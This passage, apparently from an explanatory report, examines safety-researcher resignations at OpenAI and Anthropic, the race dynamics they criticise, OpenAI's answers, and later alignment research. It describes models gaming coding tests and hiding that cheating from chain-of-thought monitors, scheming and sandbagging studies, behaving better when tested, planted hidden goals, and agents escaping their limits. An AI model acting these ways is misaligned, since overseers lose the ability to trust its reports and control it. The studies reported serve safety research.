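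Coxon's second objection would stand even if the odds were good. He thought a gamble of this size "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning that a few employees have no right to take it on everyone's behalf. He also thought that anyone who tries to "speedrun alignment" should first be extraordinarily confident that no better path is available. That standard probably applies to Leike's plan for an automated alignment researcher.

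He was optimistic about coordination among American companies because he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements to slow down together more viable. He thought preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and he didn't think the world was on track to prevent one. He urged researchers still at the companies to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves that it was happening anyway.

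### Zarkesh's letter to Anthropic

Shaya Zarkesh had more time to form a view of Anthropic. He joined in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. He left around the end of August 2026, shortly before Coxon, but did not explain why until 26 November, after hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. In Zarkesh (2026), *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, he concluded that it was hard to justify Anthropic's net effect on the world.

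Zarkesh thinks Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cares immensely about the world. But he worries that people who believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, so they find it easier to compromise on safety when putting safety first would mean losing the lead.

He thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable at all, and then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Later, he writes, it came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. He gives two examples of safety policies that Anthropic abandoned under competitive pressure. It removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions,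 and it reversed a decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't store a customer's exchanges with the model. He presumably counts the second as a safety matter because stored exchanges help a company spot misuse.

Zarkesh says Anthropic has sped up the race by pushing the frontier forward itself, by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and by helping Chinese developers through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. He worries even more about Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish views" of its competitors and China, which he believes have held back national and international cooperation.

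Zarkesh connects the two complaints by arguing that Anthropic has an incentive to keep distrusting its competitors, because it justifies its speed largely by saying that it doesn't trust them to lead. If its staff came to think better of OpenAI, they would find their own work harder to defend. He says that the more he saw competitors share Anthropic's concerns, the less comfortable he became with what he had done.

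He proposes that the companies agree on how to slow down, and he credits OpenAI with a first step. OpenAI had published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Companies guard these numbers closely because the numbers show how fast the underlying models are improving. OpenAI released them with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, and he calls this "a true olive branch".

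He doesn't think perplexity loss is a good measure. It is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do, because later training, alignment work and safety filters also matter. OpenAI may also have chosen it because a limit based on it would suit OpenAI. Shared tests of capability and alignment would be closer to the real concern, but he thinks they may be too hard to carry out as models' failures become harder to measure. Any agreement would leave room for judgement, so each company would have to trust the others to try to keep to its spirit. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic's moral outlook makes that trust especially hard for the company.

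### The argument step by step

None of the leavers sets out the whole argument, but their statements fit together roughly like this:

1. A company believes that advanced AI is dangerous, and that it matters who builds it first.
2. It believes that its competitors would be less careful.
3. It concludes that the world is safer if it stays in front, since slowing down alone would hand the lead to someone worse.
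4. Its competitors reason the same way, so nobody slows down, and each advance gives the others a reason to hurry.
5. The hurry leaves less time to solve alignment and puts pressure on oversight in every company, including the careful ones.

The blogger Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, compresses the history of the industry into the same pattern. Musk's xAI exists to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. He calls the result a "ridiculous prisoner's dilemma", but that may be too pessimistic. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A company that truly wanted to avoid catastrophe would be in a different position, as some made-up estimates of the risk can illustrate:

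| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Competitor races | Competitor slows down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Company races** | 12.5% | 5% |
| **Company slows down** | 20% | 2% |

Here the company puts the risk at 5% if it gets to superintelligence first and 20% if its competitor does. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the risk is 12.5%. The company should race if the competitor races, but slow down if the competitor slows down, because the risk is 2% if both slow down and 5% if only the company races. On these numbers, it should slow down once it is more than about 71% sure that the competitor will do the same.

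Now suppose the company trusts its competitor more and puts the risk of the competitor winning at 10% instead of 20%. The risk if both race falls to 7.5%, and the company should slow down once it is about 45% sure that its competitor will too. So distrust alone can keep a well-meaning company racing, which is Zarkesh's point. It also shows why Brundage cared so much about verification, because a company that can check what its competitor is doing doesn't need to guess. If companies also race for money or prestige, better information may not be enough, and someone outside has to enforce a limit. Adler's regulation and Coxon's ban address that case.

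Coxon describes the two companies differently, and the argument above fits only Anthropic well. He wrote that staff there understand the stakes but "are locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. His account also supports the claim that moving to a more careful company does not solve the problem.

But Coxon wrote that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People who haven't absorbed the danger can hurry without distrusting a competitor, so the first three steps don't explain their behaviour. The problem sounds more like the one Leike and Robinson described, a company culture that doesn't take the risk seriously enough. If so, the race is only part of the explanation, and persuading OpenAI's staff would do some good. Coxon's account of OpenAI deserves more weight than his account of Anthropic, because he spent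 most of his three years at OpenAI.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic argues that it does more good as a careful company at the front than it would by withdrawing, because less careful developers would continue without it and it would lose its influence over how the industry behaves. Amodei responded to Coxon by saying that he agreed with him "much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building, according to paddo. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, which cites the Associated Press, reports that the company also claimed to be putting safety first wherever it conflicts with speed.

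Zarkesh accepts a good part of this. He sees "real value" in a company being competitive enough to influence the others, and he credits Anthropic with precedents on safety and transparency, useful alignment research, and work on regulation. He also lists sacrifices it made without waiting for its competitors: bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next big pretraining run, and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. He doesn't ask Anthropic to close, and he thinks it's now in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better, if it can question its low opinion of its competitors.

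Brundage thought that people working at OpenAI could improve its culture, which matters because companies rather than regulators make most of the decisions. Coxon agrees that Anthropic understands the stakes but rejects the conclusion it draws from them. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead. Leike accepted Anthropic's conclusion in practice when he moved there. Alberto mentions a move in the other direction by Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk and left Anthropic for OpenAI.

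The sacrifices on Zarkesh's list are a problem for the strict version of the race argument, in which nobody slows down. Anthropic delayed a large training run on its own, and OpenAI gave away information its competitors could use. But these steps are small compared with a general slowdown, and Anthropic made its sacrifices while remaining one of the leaders, so they don't show whether it would accept falling behind. Zarkesh says the bar for decisions that risked this seemed disturbingly high.

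It is harder to judge whether Anthropic's good influence outweighs the speed it adds, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies would have gone without it. Zarkesh's judgement that the balance is negative is informed, but he offers no estimate. Anthropic has the same difficulty showing that the balance is positive.

### What each leaver judged

The table covers the leavers who have made substantial public statements about their company or the industry. An empty cell means the person didn't address the point in their main statements on leaving or in later testimony. Only a few judged technical methods, and Leike's judgement was favourable.

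| Leaver | Technical methods | Resources | Company culture | Leadership | The race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saunders (OpenAI, February 2024) | | | Security flaws for long periods | Lost faith that OpenAI would decide responsibly on its own | Every company has the same incentive to release quickly |
| Kokotajlo (OpenAI, April 2024) | | | | Lost trust | |
| Sutskever (OpenAI, May 2024) | | | | Expressed confidence | |
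| Leike (OpenAI, May 2024) | Listed weak-to-strong generalisation as an achievement | Team sometimes short of compute | Safety behind "shiny products" | Wrong priorities | |
| Brundage (OpenAI, October 2024) | | | Improving, with substantial gaps left | | Nobody is ready, and companies have reasons to cut corners |
| Adler (OpenAI, late 2024) | No company has a solution | | | | A "bad equilibrium" that speeds everyone up |
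| Campbell (OpenAI, late 2024) | | No suitable job after her team closed | More commercial, less focused on research | New directors lacked the same safety experience | |
| Sharma (Anthropic, February 2026) | | | Constant pressure to set values aside | | |
| Zarkesh (Anthropic, August 2026) | | | Shared biases about competitors | Well-meaning, but too distrustful | Anthropic speeds it up |
| Coxon (Anthropic, September 2026) | Models are getting harder to monitor | | Many at OpenAI haven't absorbed the stakes | | The main fault, at both companies |
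| Robinson (OpenAI, autumn 2026) | Trial and error guarantees failures | | Overconfident, always sprinting to the next launch | | No company is careful enough |

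## OpenAI's answer and what happened to the work

OpenAI gave no detailed public answer to most of the people in the table who left. It answered Leike within a day and has kept to the same main points since. Its leaders say that safety is hard, that they take it seriously, and that the work is best done inside the teams that build the models. They also say that the Superalignment team's work continued after the team ended, a claim outsiders can partly check.

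### The replies of May 2024

Altman replied to Leike's thread the day it appeared. He thanked Leike for his contributions to alignment research and safety culture, and wrote that "he's right we have a lot more to do", as Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024) quotes him. He promised a longer post, which Brockman published the next day, Saturday 18 May, and signed for both of them.

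The full text is in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI, called for international governance of it before such calls were popular, and helped pioneer methods of testing AI systems for catastrophic risks. They gave GPT-4 as an example of safe deployment, saying that OpenAI's staff had done a great deal of work on it before release and had kept improving its behaviour afterwards as they learned from how people used it.

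They expected the future to be harder, with systems made of several models and tools taking actions for their users. Delivering these systems safely would need "an enormous amount of foundational work", including solutions to problems such as scalable oversight. They didn't know when OpenAI would reach its own safety bar for such releases, and wrote that it was fine if this delayed the releases.

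Leike would probably have agreed with much of that, since scalable oversight had been part of his team's job. But he had complained that OpenAI was doing too little to prepare for the next generations of models, and Altman and Brockman mostly defended its work on the current one. They promised safety research "targeting different timescales" without saying who would do the long-range part or how much compute those people would get. They didn't mention the Superalignment team or dispute Leike's statement that it had sometimes run short of compute.

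### Merging the team into research

In 2024, OpenAI explained its decision to end the separate team only briefly, telling Bloomberg that integration would help it reach its safety goals. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a fuller explanation in July 2026, after another such merger. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which draws on a Wired report, quotes him as saying that safety work needs "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. In a memo to staff, he added that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever.

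The argument has some force. If a separate team finds a fault in a finished model, fixing it means a delay, and the people who know how to fix it are on another team. A group that both builds and checks the model can change the training before the fault develops. Work on long-term safety has also helped current products. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, notes that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models came from researchers who were mainly worried about future ones.

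Axios reported that Google and Meta had also broken up or scattered their responsibility and safety teams, with the same justification. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in company decisions. The Information described the Superalignment team as an intended check on the researchers developing OpenAI's models. Two days before Leike's thread, The Information had reported that the research organisation had absorbed the team, which means the people the team was meant to check had taken it over.

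Integration works best for faults that current models have, because a product team will notice those and want to fix them. The Superalignment team was working on the safety of models that didn't exist yet. No launch depended on its results, so a manager with a deadline had little reason to protect its time. OpenAI seemed to recognise this in 2023, when it announced the team as an addition to its work on the safety of current models. It never publicly explained why that reasoning no longer applied ten months later.

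### Iterative deployment as a way of learning

OpenAI's broader defence rests on iterative deployment, and its fullest statement of the case is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI used to think of AGI as a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. On that view, developers can only practise for the jump, and they should treat weak systems with far more caution than their abilities deserve. OpenAI says this is why it initially held back GPT-2, its language model of 2019.
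2. It now thinks of AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems.
3. If each system resembles the last, people can learn how to make the next one safe by studying the current one.
4. Real use exposes threats that laboratory tests miss, and gradual releases give society time to adapt. So deployment helps safety.

OpenAI qualified this by saying that lessons from earlier models and training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It said some future models might be too risky to release widely, and that it might restrict those to trusted users or release only tools the models had developed. It also said it would stack several safeguards so that an accident could happen only if all of them failed, citing aerospace and nuclear power as examples of this approach. Robinson later accused the company of falling short of much the same standard.

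The post quickly drew objections. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting its own history. He had worked on the release of GPT-2, which OpenAI published in stages, and he regarded it as an early example of iterative deployment rather than of the opposite approach. He also thought OpenAI was subtly shifting the burden of proof, so that it would release a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

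The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about extinction from AI, objected to the first principle on OpenAI's list, embracing uncertainty. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, uncertainty is a reason to wait until people know how to build it safely. OpenAI treats the same uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and learn on the way.

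Much of this disagreement is about whether developers can recover from their mistakes, which is a separate question from whether progress is gradual. For example, a model could get slightly better each month at escaping from its sandbox but fail every time until one attempt succeeds. What happens after that escape may be nothing like what happened after the failed attempts. OpenAI's argument depends on both gradual progress and recoverable failures, and OpenAI mostly defends the first in its post.

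In October 2026, OpenAI replied to Robinson with a narrower claim, that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, spokesperson Drew Pusateri also told TechCrunch that the company was working to keep its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that it was tightening the security of its test environments, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring.

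By then OpenAI could point to examples. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused some of its training and moved resources towards safety. In September it held back a new model. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, had no obvious reason to flatter him, but she called holding the model back "a good decision" in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). But OpenAI slowed down after its own agents had escaped their limits. A defender of iterative deployment would say that the company noticed a problem and corrected it, while Robinson complained that the company had to experience the problem before correcting it.

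### Who took over the research

OpenAI made Schulman the scientific lead for alignment when the Superalignment team ended, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. He had helped lead post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw language model into an assistant, according to CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To ‘Gain New Perspectives’*. That gave him a lot of practical experience with alignment, mostly on products.

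Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024, less than three months later. "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI," he wrote in his farewell, adding that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in it and that his decision was personal (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*).

No other researcher who left has said anything as helpful to OpenAI's case, and Schulman had been in charge of the work. He may have been being polite, as people often are when they leave a company they helped found. But he also said he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment alongside people "deeply engaged" with it, and he went to a competitor, Anthropic, to do so. That suggests OpenAI no longer had enough of those people, whatever its leaders were willing to spend. He left Anthropic after about five months to join the start-up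 of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief.

Other senior people left safety roles in the same period. OpenAI transferred Aleksander Mądry, who ran its work on catastrophic risks, to other research in mid-2024. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former senior employee found this particularly alarming because Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with real power. Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, left OpenAI later that year.

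On 28 May 2024 OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards, Fortune (2024) reported. Altman was initially a member. That September OpenAI made the committee an independent committee of the board, with Kolter as chair and the power to delay a release. The committee doesn't do alignment research or decide how much compute the researchers get.

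OpenAI also closed two teams whose work differed from the Superalignment team's, though their names suggest otherwise. The AGI Readiness team, which ended when Brundage left in October 2024, had advised the company on policy. The Mission Alignment team, which Altman announced in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, was meant to promote OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, so the "alignment" in its name had little to do with training methods. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that by February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded it, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist".

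Achiam resigned that July after nearly nine years at the company. He said he had been considering it for some time and could work on AI safety from outside, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026). The end of these two teams left OpenAI with fewer people whose whole job was to ask whether the company was ready for what it was building, though it is not much evidence about technical research.

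The largest reorganisation came the same month, when OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, until then its head of alignment. Johannes Heidecke, who had succeeded Weng as head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain temporarily took his post. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, calls this the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. That count must exclude the Superalignment team's dissolution, which happened 26 months earlier.

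The merger can be interpreted more kindly, because it gave an alignment researcher control of a larger part of the company. But Glaese now has to run both safety and research, while Chen says the pace of releases is making safety harder to coordinate. When safety and research conflict, she has to resolve the conflict herself before anyone else hears about it.

### The count of August 2024

Three months after the Superalignment team ended, Kokotajlo told Goldman that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term AGI safety had gone, leaving about 16 of roughly 30 people. Goldman describes AGI safety as techniques for making sure that a future AGI doesn't pose catastrophic danger.

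This is one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left, and nobody has published the list behind it. But Goldman's article names ten people who left, including Leike and Sutskever, and adding Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and Kokotajlo makes 14, the difference between 30 and 16. The match may be a coincidence, since Kokotajlo didn't say whom he had counted, but it makes his figure more credible.

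The number is less informative about why people left. Kokotajlo thought they were "individually giving up" as the company became more commercial, but he admitted that he couldn't speak for all of them. Schulman is included in the count but denied leaving over a lack of support, and OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. The count also leaves out anyone the company hired to replace them, and it doesn't measure the company's work on the safety of current models, where most of the 200 people in Kolter's testimony presumably worked.

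Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish work on the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had more and more influence over what was appropriate to publish. But he said that some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. As one of the company's harshest critics, he had no reason to invent that. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate, but did not address the count.

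### What OpenAI published after the team ended

The papers that OpenAI's researchers went on to publish show which parts of the 2023 programme survived.

In June 2024, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a model to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT, partly by having contractors insert bugs and describe them. For mistakes ChatGPT had made naturally, human judges preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that weren't there, but a person working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone and caught about as many real bugs.

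The paper is about scalable oversight, which was part of the July 2023 plan. But it is weak evidence that the work continued, because Leike co-wrote it and his old team must have done much of the research before he left.

In December 2024, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described a training technique called deliberative alignment. They taught OpenAI's o1 models the text of the company's safety rules, then trained them to reason through the relevant ones before answering. The models became better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests, although improving one usually worsens the other.

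The technique comes more from OpenAI's work on current products than from the Superalignment programme. People wrote the rules and can generally tell whether an answer follows them, whereas the 2023 team worried about answers that people can't judge.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues came much closer to that worry in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it acts. The model sometimes cheated on coding tasks, for example by making a program exit early so that the tests never ran. They had GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the written reasoning and look for cheating. GPT-4o caught far more than a monitor that saw only the model's actions.

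They then tried penalising the model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. A little of this training helped, but with too much, the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the monitor no longer detected it. Because using the monitor to correct the model can make the monitor ineffective, the researchers advised against applying this kind of pressure to a model's written reasoning.

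This is perhaps the clearest continuation of the old programme. A weaker supervisor has to judge a stronger model, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, which Bowen Baker and Leo Gao had also worked on. Mądry was also an author, which suggests that his 2024 transfer ended his authority over safety more than his research on it.

**Planted goals.** In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 kinds of test unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also planted a hidden goal in a model before giving it the same training. Afterwards the model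 largely stopped pursuing the goal, though further probing still found misbehaviour.

The third item in the 2023 plan was to plant a fault and see whether a method could deal with it, so this work also continues the programme. It shares a weakness with the automated audits that Leike relies on, because the models often recognised tests and behaved better when they did. This may explain part of the improvement.

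OpenAI has also kept the idea behind the automated alignment researcher. In its 2025 post, it said it believes greater intelligence "can be harnessed to align superintelligence", but admitted that this is unproven. It set no deadline this time. Its alignment researchers later started a blog for early results. In the first post, *Hello World*, they say that the company has dedicated teams for alignment and safety but that the research is "the shared work of many teams".

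### What the merger cost

Together these papers show that OpenAI continued to do alignment research after it dissolved the team. The researchers who stayed kept working on the central problem of 2023, and some of their results are important. Published papers can't show how much more they would have done with the original team, or what Kokotajlo's "chilling effect" may have kept from being published.

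The evidence better supports a different claim, that the work lost a protected budget and an advocate at executive level. OpenAI had publicly promised the Superalignment team a fixed share of compute. It never kept that promise, according to Fortune (2024), but the team could still cite it when asking for more. Altman and Brockman didn't renew the promise in their reply, and OpenAI named no share of compute for alignment in its 2025 post. Once the researchers worked inside other groups, they had to compete for chips with everyone else there.

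Sutskever was the advocate, and as cofounder and chief scientist he could argue with Altman almost as an equal. His exit finally prompted Leike to resign, according to the Bloomberg report that PYMNTS summarises. Schulman had similar standing but stayed less than three months in the role. Glaese is also senior, but alignment is only part of her job.

Some of that influence may be coming back. Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, co-wrote the paper on monitoring and said in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow down (Cawley, 2026, *'No one is prepared for the consequences'*). Paul Christiano joined the board in 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped invent RLHF, so he can judge the company's technical claims himself. But directors don't decide who gets chips next month, although they can question executives and vote on their plans, and Pachocki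 also has to build the models he is worried about.

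## How much a resignation proves

Anyone can read the papers OpenAI published after it dissolved the Superalignment team, but people outside the company can't check most of what Leike, Coxon and the others saw at work. Outsiders have to decide how much to infer from the resignations and complaints. Sceptics think they should infer very little, and several of the sceptics' reasons are good.

### Ordinary reasons for leaving

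AI researchers change jobs constantly. CNN (2026) described a few days in February 2026 when several people left for unrelated reasons. Sharma resigned from Anthropic and warned that the world was in peril. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, left OpenAI over its advertising plans, because people had confided in ChatGPT without expecting anyone to have an ulterior motive. Two cofounders of xAI quit within 24 hours of each other. Their reasons were unclear, though Musk said a reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people". Reports also emerged that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee and said her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

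Only Sharma's statement was about catastrophe, and he said little about Anthropic in it. The company pointed out that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

Other people left OpenAI because of its research strategy. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), which draws on ten current and former employees, names Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, among those who left as the company moved resources from experimental work to ChatGPT. Mark Chen rejected that account. The complaint resembles Leike's in that long-term work was losing out to a product, but a researcher who wants to try new kinds of model may not be particularly worried about safety.

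Money matters too. Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) reports that current and former staff attributed departures there to large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. The reported reasons did not include safety. Others leave to start companies. According to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*, Murati took about 20 former OpenAI employees to hers, including Barret Zoph, who returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

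Sutskever's resignation is the hardest to interpret. He had helped remove the chief executive, who then returned and stayed on, and that would be reason enough to leave. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists him among the researchers raising the alarm and says he left over how OpenAI handled safety research, while Verdict attributes his exit to the company's commercial direction. Either explanation could be right, but Sutskever never gave either reason himself.

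Someone can also give up a safety job without leaving the company or complaining. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks from Mądry in 2024. Obsolete reported that he stepped down the next year to become an "intern" on a healthcare team at OpenAI, saying that years of management had disconnected him from hands-on work. Obsolete described the move as part of a worrying pattern. It may have been, but nothing Candela said supports that.

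### Turnover at OpenAI and elsewhere

If something was unusually wrong at OpenAI, we might expect more people to leave it than to leave its competitors. Two sets of figures allow a rough comparison. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, calculated what share of people hired at least two years earlier had stayed at the company for two years. Zeki Data, a British firm whose analysis Nolan reported, counted how many researchers and engineers each company hired for every one who left.

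| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire found that OpenAI lost about a third of its new hires within two years, compared with a fifth at Anthropic. OpenAI's rate is high for an AI company but roughly normal for a large technology company. Engineers were also eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. But the ratio for DeepMind was nearly eleven to one, so Anthropic was attracting people from other labs too, which SignalFire attributes partly to its being the "hot new startup".

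The data are weak in several ways. SignalFire took employment dates from public LinkedIn profiles, covered all kinds of staff, and studied 2023 and 2024, which include the week when OpenAI removed and reinstated Altman. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that retention is not easy to assess at AI start-ups because they are so small and young. The figures also go out of date quickly, since DeepMind had about 12 hires per departure in 2023. The report's next edition, SignalFire (2026), has no retention figures for individual AI companies.

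Zeki's figures cover a more relevant group, 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, but its ratio depends on growth as well as departures. A company that hires fast gets a high ratio even if its staff leave at an ordinary rate. A crude correction is possible using Zeki's estimates that research and engineering headcount has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. If those rates held in 2025, OpenAI still lost these staff at a higher rate, with departures equal to about 21% of its headcount at the start of the year, compared with about 7% at Anthropic.

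Neither source separates out safety researchers or records why anyone left. The closest figure is Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's roughly 30 long-term safety staff had left by August 2024, most of them that year. That is well above the company's ordinary turnover, even allowing for the group's small size and Kokotajlo's being a critic of OpenAI. Ordinary turnover can explain some of these departures but probably not all of them.

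### Who gets heard, and who follows whom

Researchers who leave happy post a thank-you note that few people outside the company read. Critics get headlines, and the size of their audience depends on much besides the strength of their evidence. Far more people saw Coxon's thread than Leike's. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks the event itself was "fairly innocuous", one more researcher quitting over safety. He attributes the reaction to the fact that "fear sells" and to a change in the public mood after the attack on Hugging Face and a run of AI breakthroughs.

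A fair tally of insiders' predictions also has to include failed warnings, which people tend to leave out. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was wrong.

Nathan Lambert, also an AI researcher, focuses more on how the companies affect their employees' judgement. He writes that people at these companies, Anthropic above all, "operate with a religious energy", and that living among them distorts anyone's understanding of technical progress. Someone who arrives expecting catastrophe, or learns to expect it there, may see haste as reckless when it would look normal at any other company. Lambert doesn't doubt Coxon's sincerity. He admits that the people who bet early on AI have forecast its abilities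 better than he has, but he doesn't think this makes them right about what comes next.

Alberto notes that Coxon had never spoken publicly about his fears before he resigned. This is weak evidence that he was not a campaigner who had made up his mind long ago, though he may have held the same views privately for years.

The researchers who left also know one another. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that researchers who start their own companies often bring "some of their friends with them". In the summer of 2026 the Nobel laureate John Jumper moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, and two colleagues from the same project soon followed. The safety researchers who left OpenAI had ties at least as close. Leike, Burns, Kirchner and Wu wrote a paper together, Campbell worked with Brundage, and Adler commented on a draft of Brundage's farewell. Kokotajlo publicly thanked Coxon for his post, according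 to NDTV.

Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal for his announcement, and Lambert suspects that he told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the word. Lambert considers this normal practice rather than a conspiracy. If he is right about the groups, some of the support that day was organized in advance among people who already agreed with Coxon.

### An example with invented numbers

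A simple calculation can show how much these objections matter. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that 200 companies have alignment efforts and half of those efforts are failing. Suppose also that a critical resignation has a 60% chance of happening if the effort is failing and a 30% chance if it isn't. We would then expect critical resignations at 60 of the failing companies and 30 of the others. If we knew only that a company had had such a resignation, the chance that its effort was failing would be 60 out of 90, or 67%, up from 50%.

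The general rule, Bayes' rule, is easiest to use with odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if failing ÷ chance of the evidence if not)

Here the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1. A second critic who judges the company independently doubles them to 4:1, or 80%. Five resignations by independent critics would bring them to 32:1, or 97%.

Suppose the second person to resign is a friend of the first and half the time follows them out whether or not the effort is failing. The second resignation then has an 80% chance if the effort is failing (50% from following, plus half of 60%) and a 65% chance if it isn't. Those chances are close, so the second resignation adds little evidence of failure.

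| How the second person decides | Chance they resign if the effort is failing | Chance if it isn't | Probability of failure after both resignations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always independently | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Follows the first person half the time | 80% | 65% | 71% |
| Follows four times in five | 92% | 86% | 68% |
| Always follows | 100% | 100% | 67% |

In the last row, the second resignation adds no evidence, and more of the same kind wouldn't either. Campbell's account is therefore stronger evidence than another complaint from Leike's own team would be, because she worked in a different part of OpenAI and based her view partly on different events.

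The size of the organisation also matters, because in a large enough one somebody will resign in protest almost regardless of whether the safety effort is failing. Suppose each of the roughly 200 safety staff in Kolter's testimony has a 1% chance of leaving in protest in a given year if the effort is failing, and half that if it isn't. The chance of at least one protest is then 87% in the first case and 63% in the second, so seeing one raises the probability of failure only from 50% to 58%. The number of critics is better evidence than the existence of one, although friendship between leavers inflates that number.

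How much a resignation proves depends mostly on how often a healthy effort would produce critics. Someone who thinks AI safety researchers would denounce almost any company might put that chance at 55% instead of 30%, and a critical resignation would then raise their confidence that the effort was unhealthy only from 50% to 52%. Someone who thinks researchers rarely turn on a company that treats their work well might put the chance at 10%, and the same resignation would raise their confidence from 50% to 86%. Lambert and Salib disagree about roughly this chance.

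### Why the warnings still count

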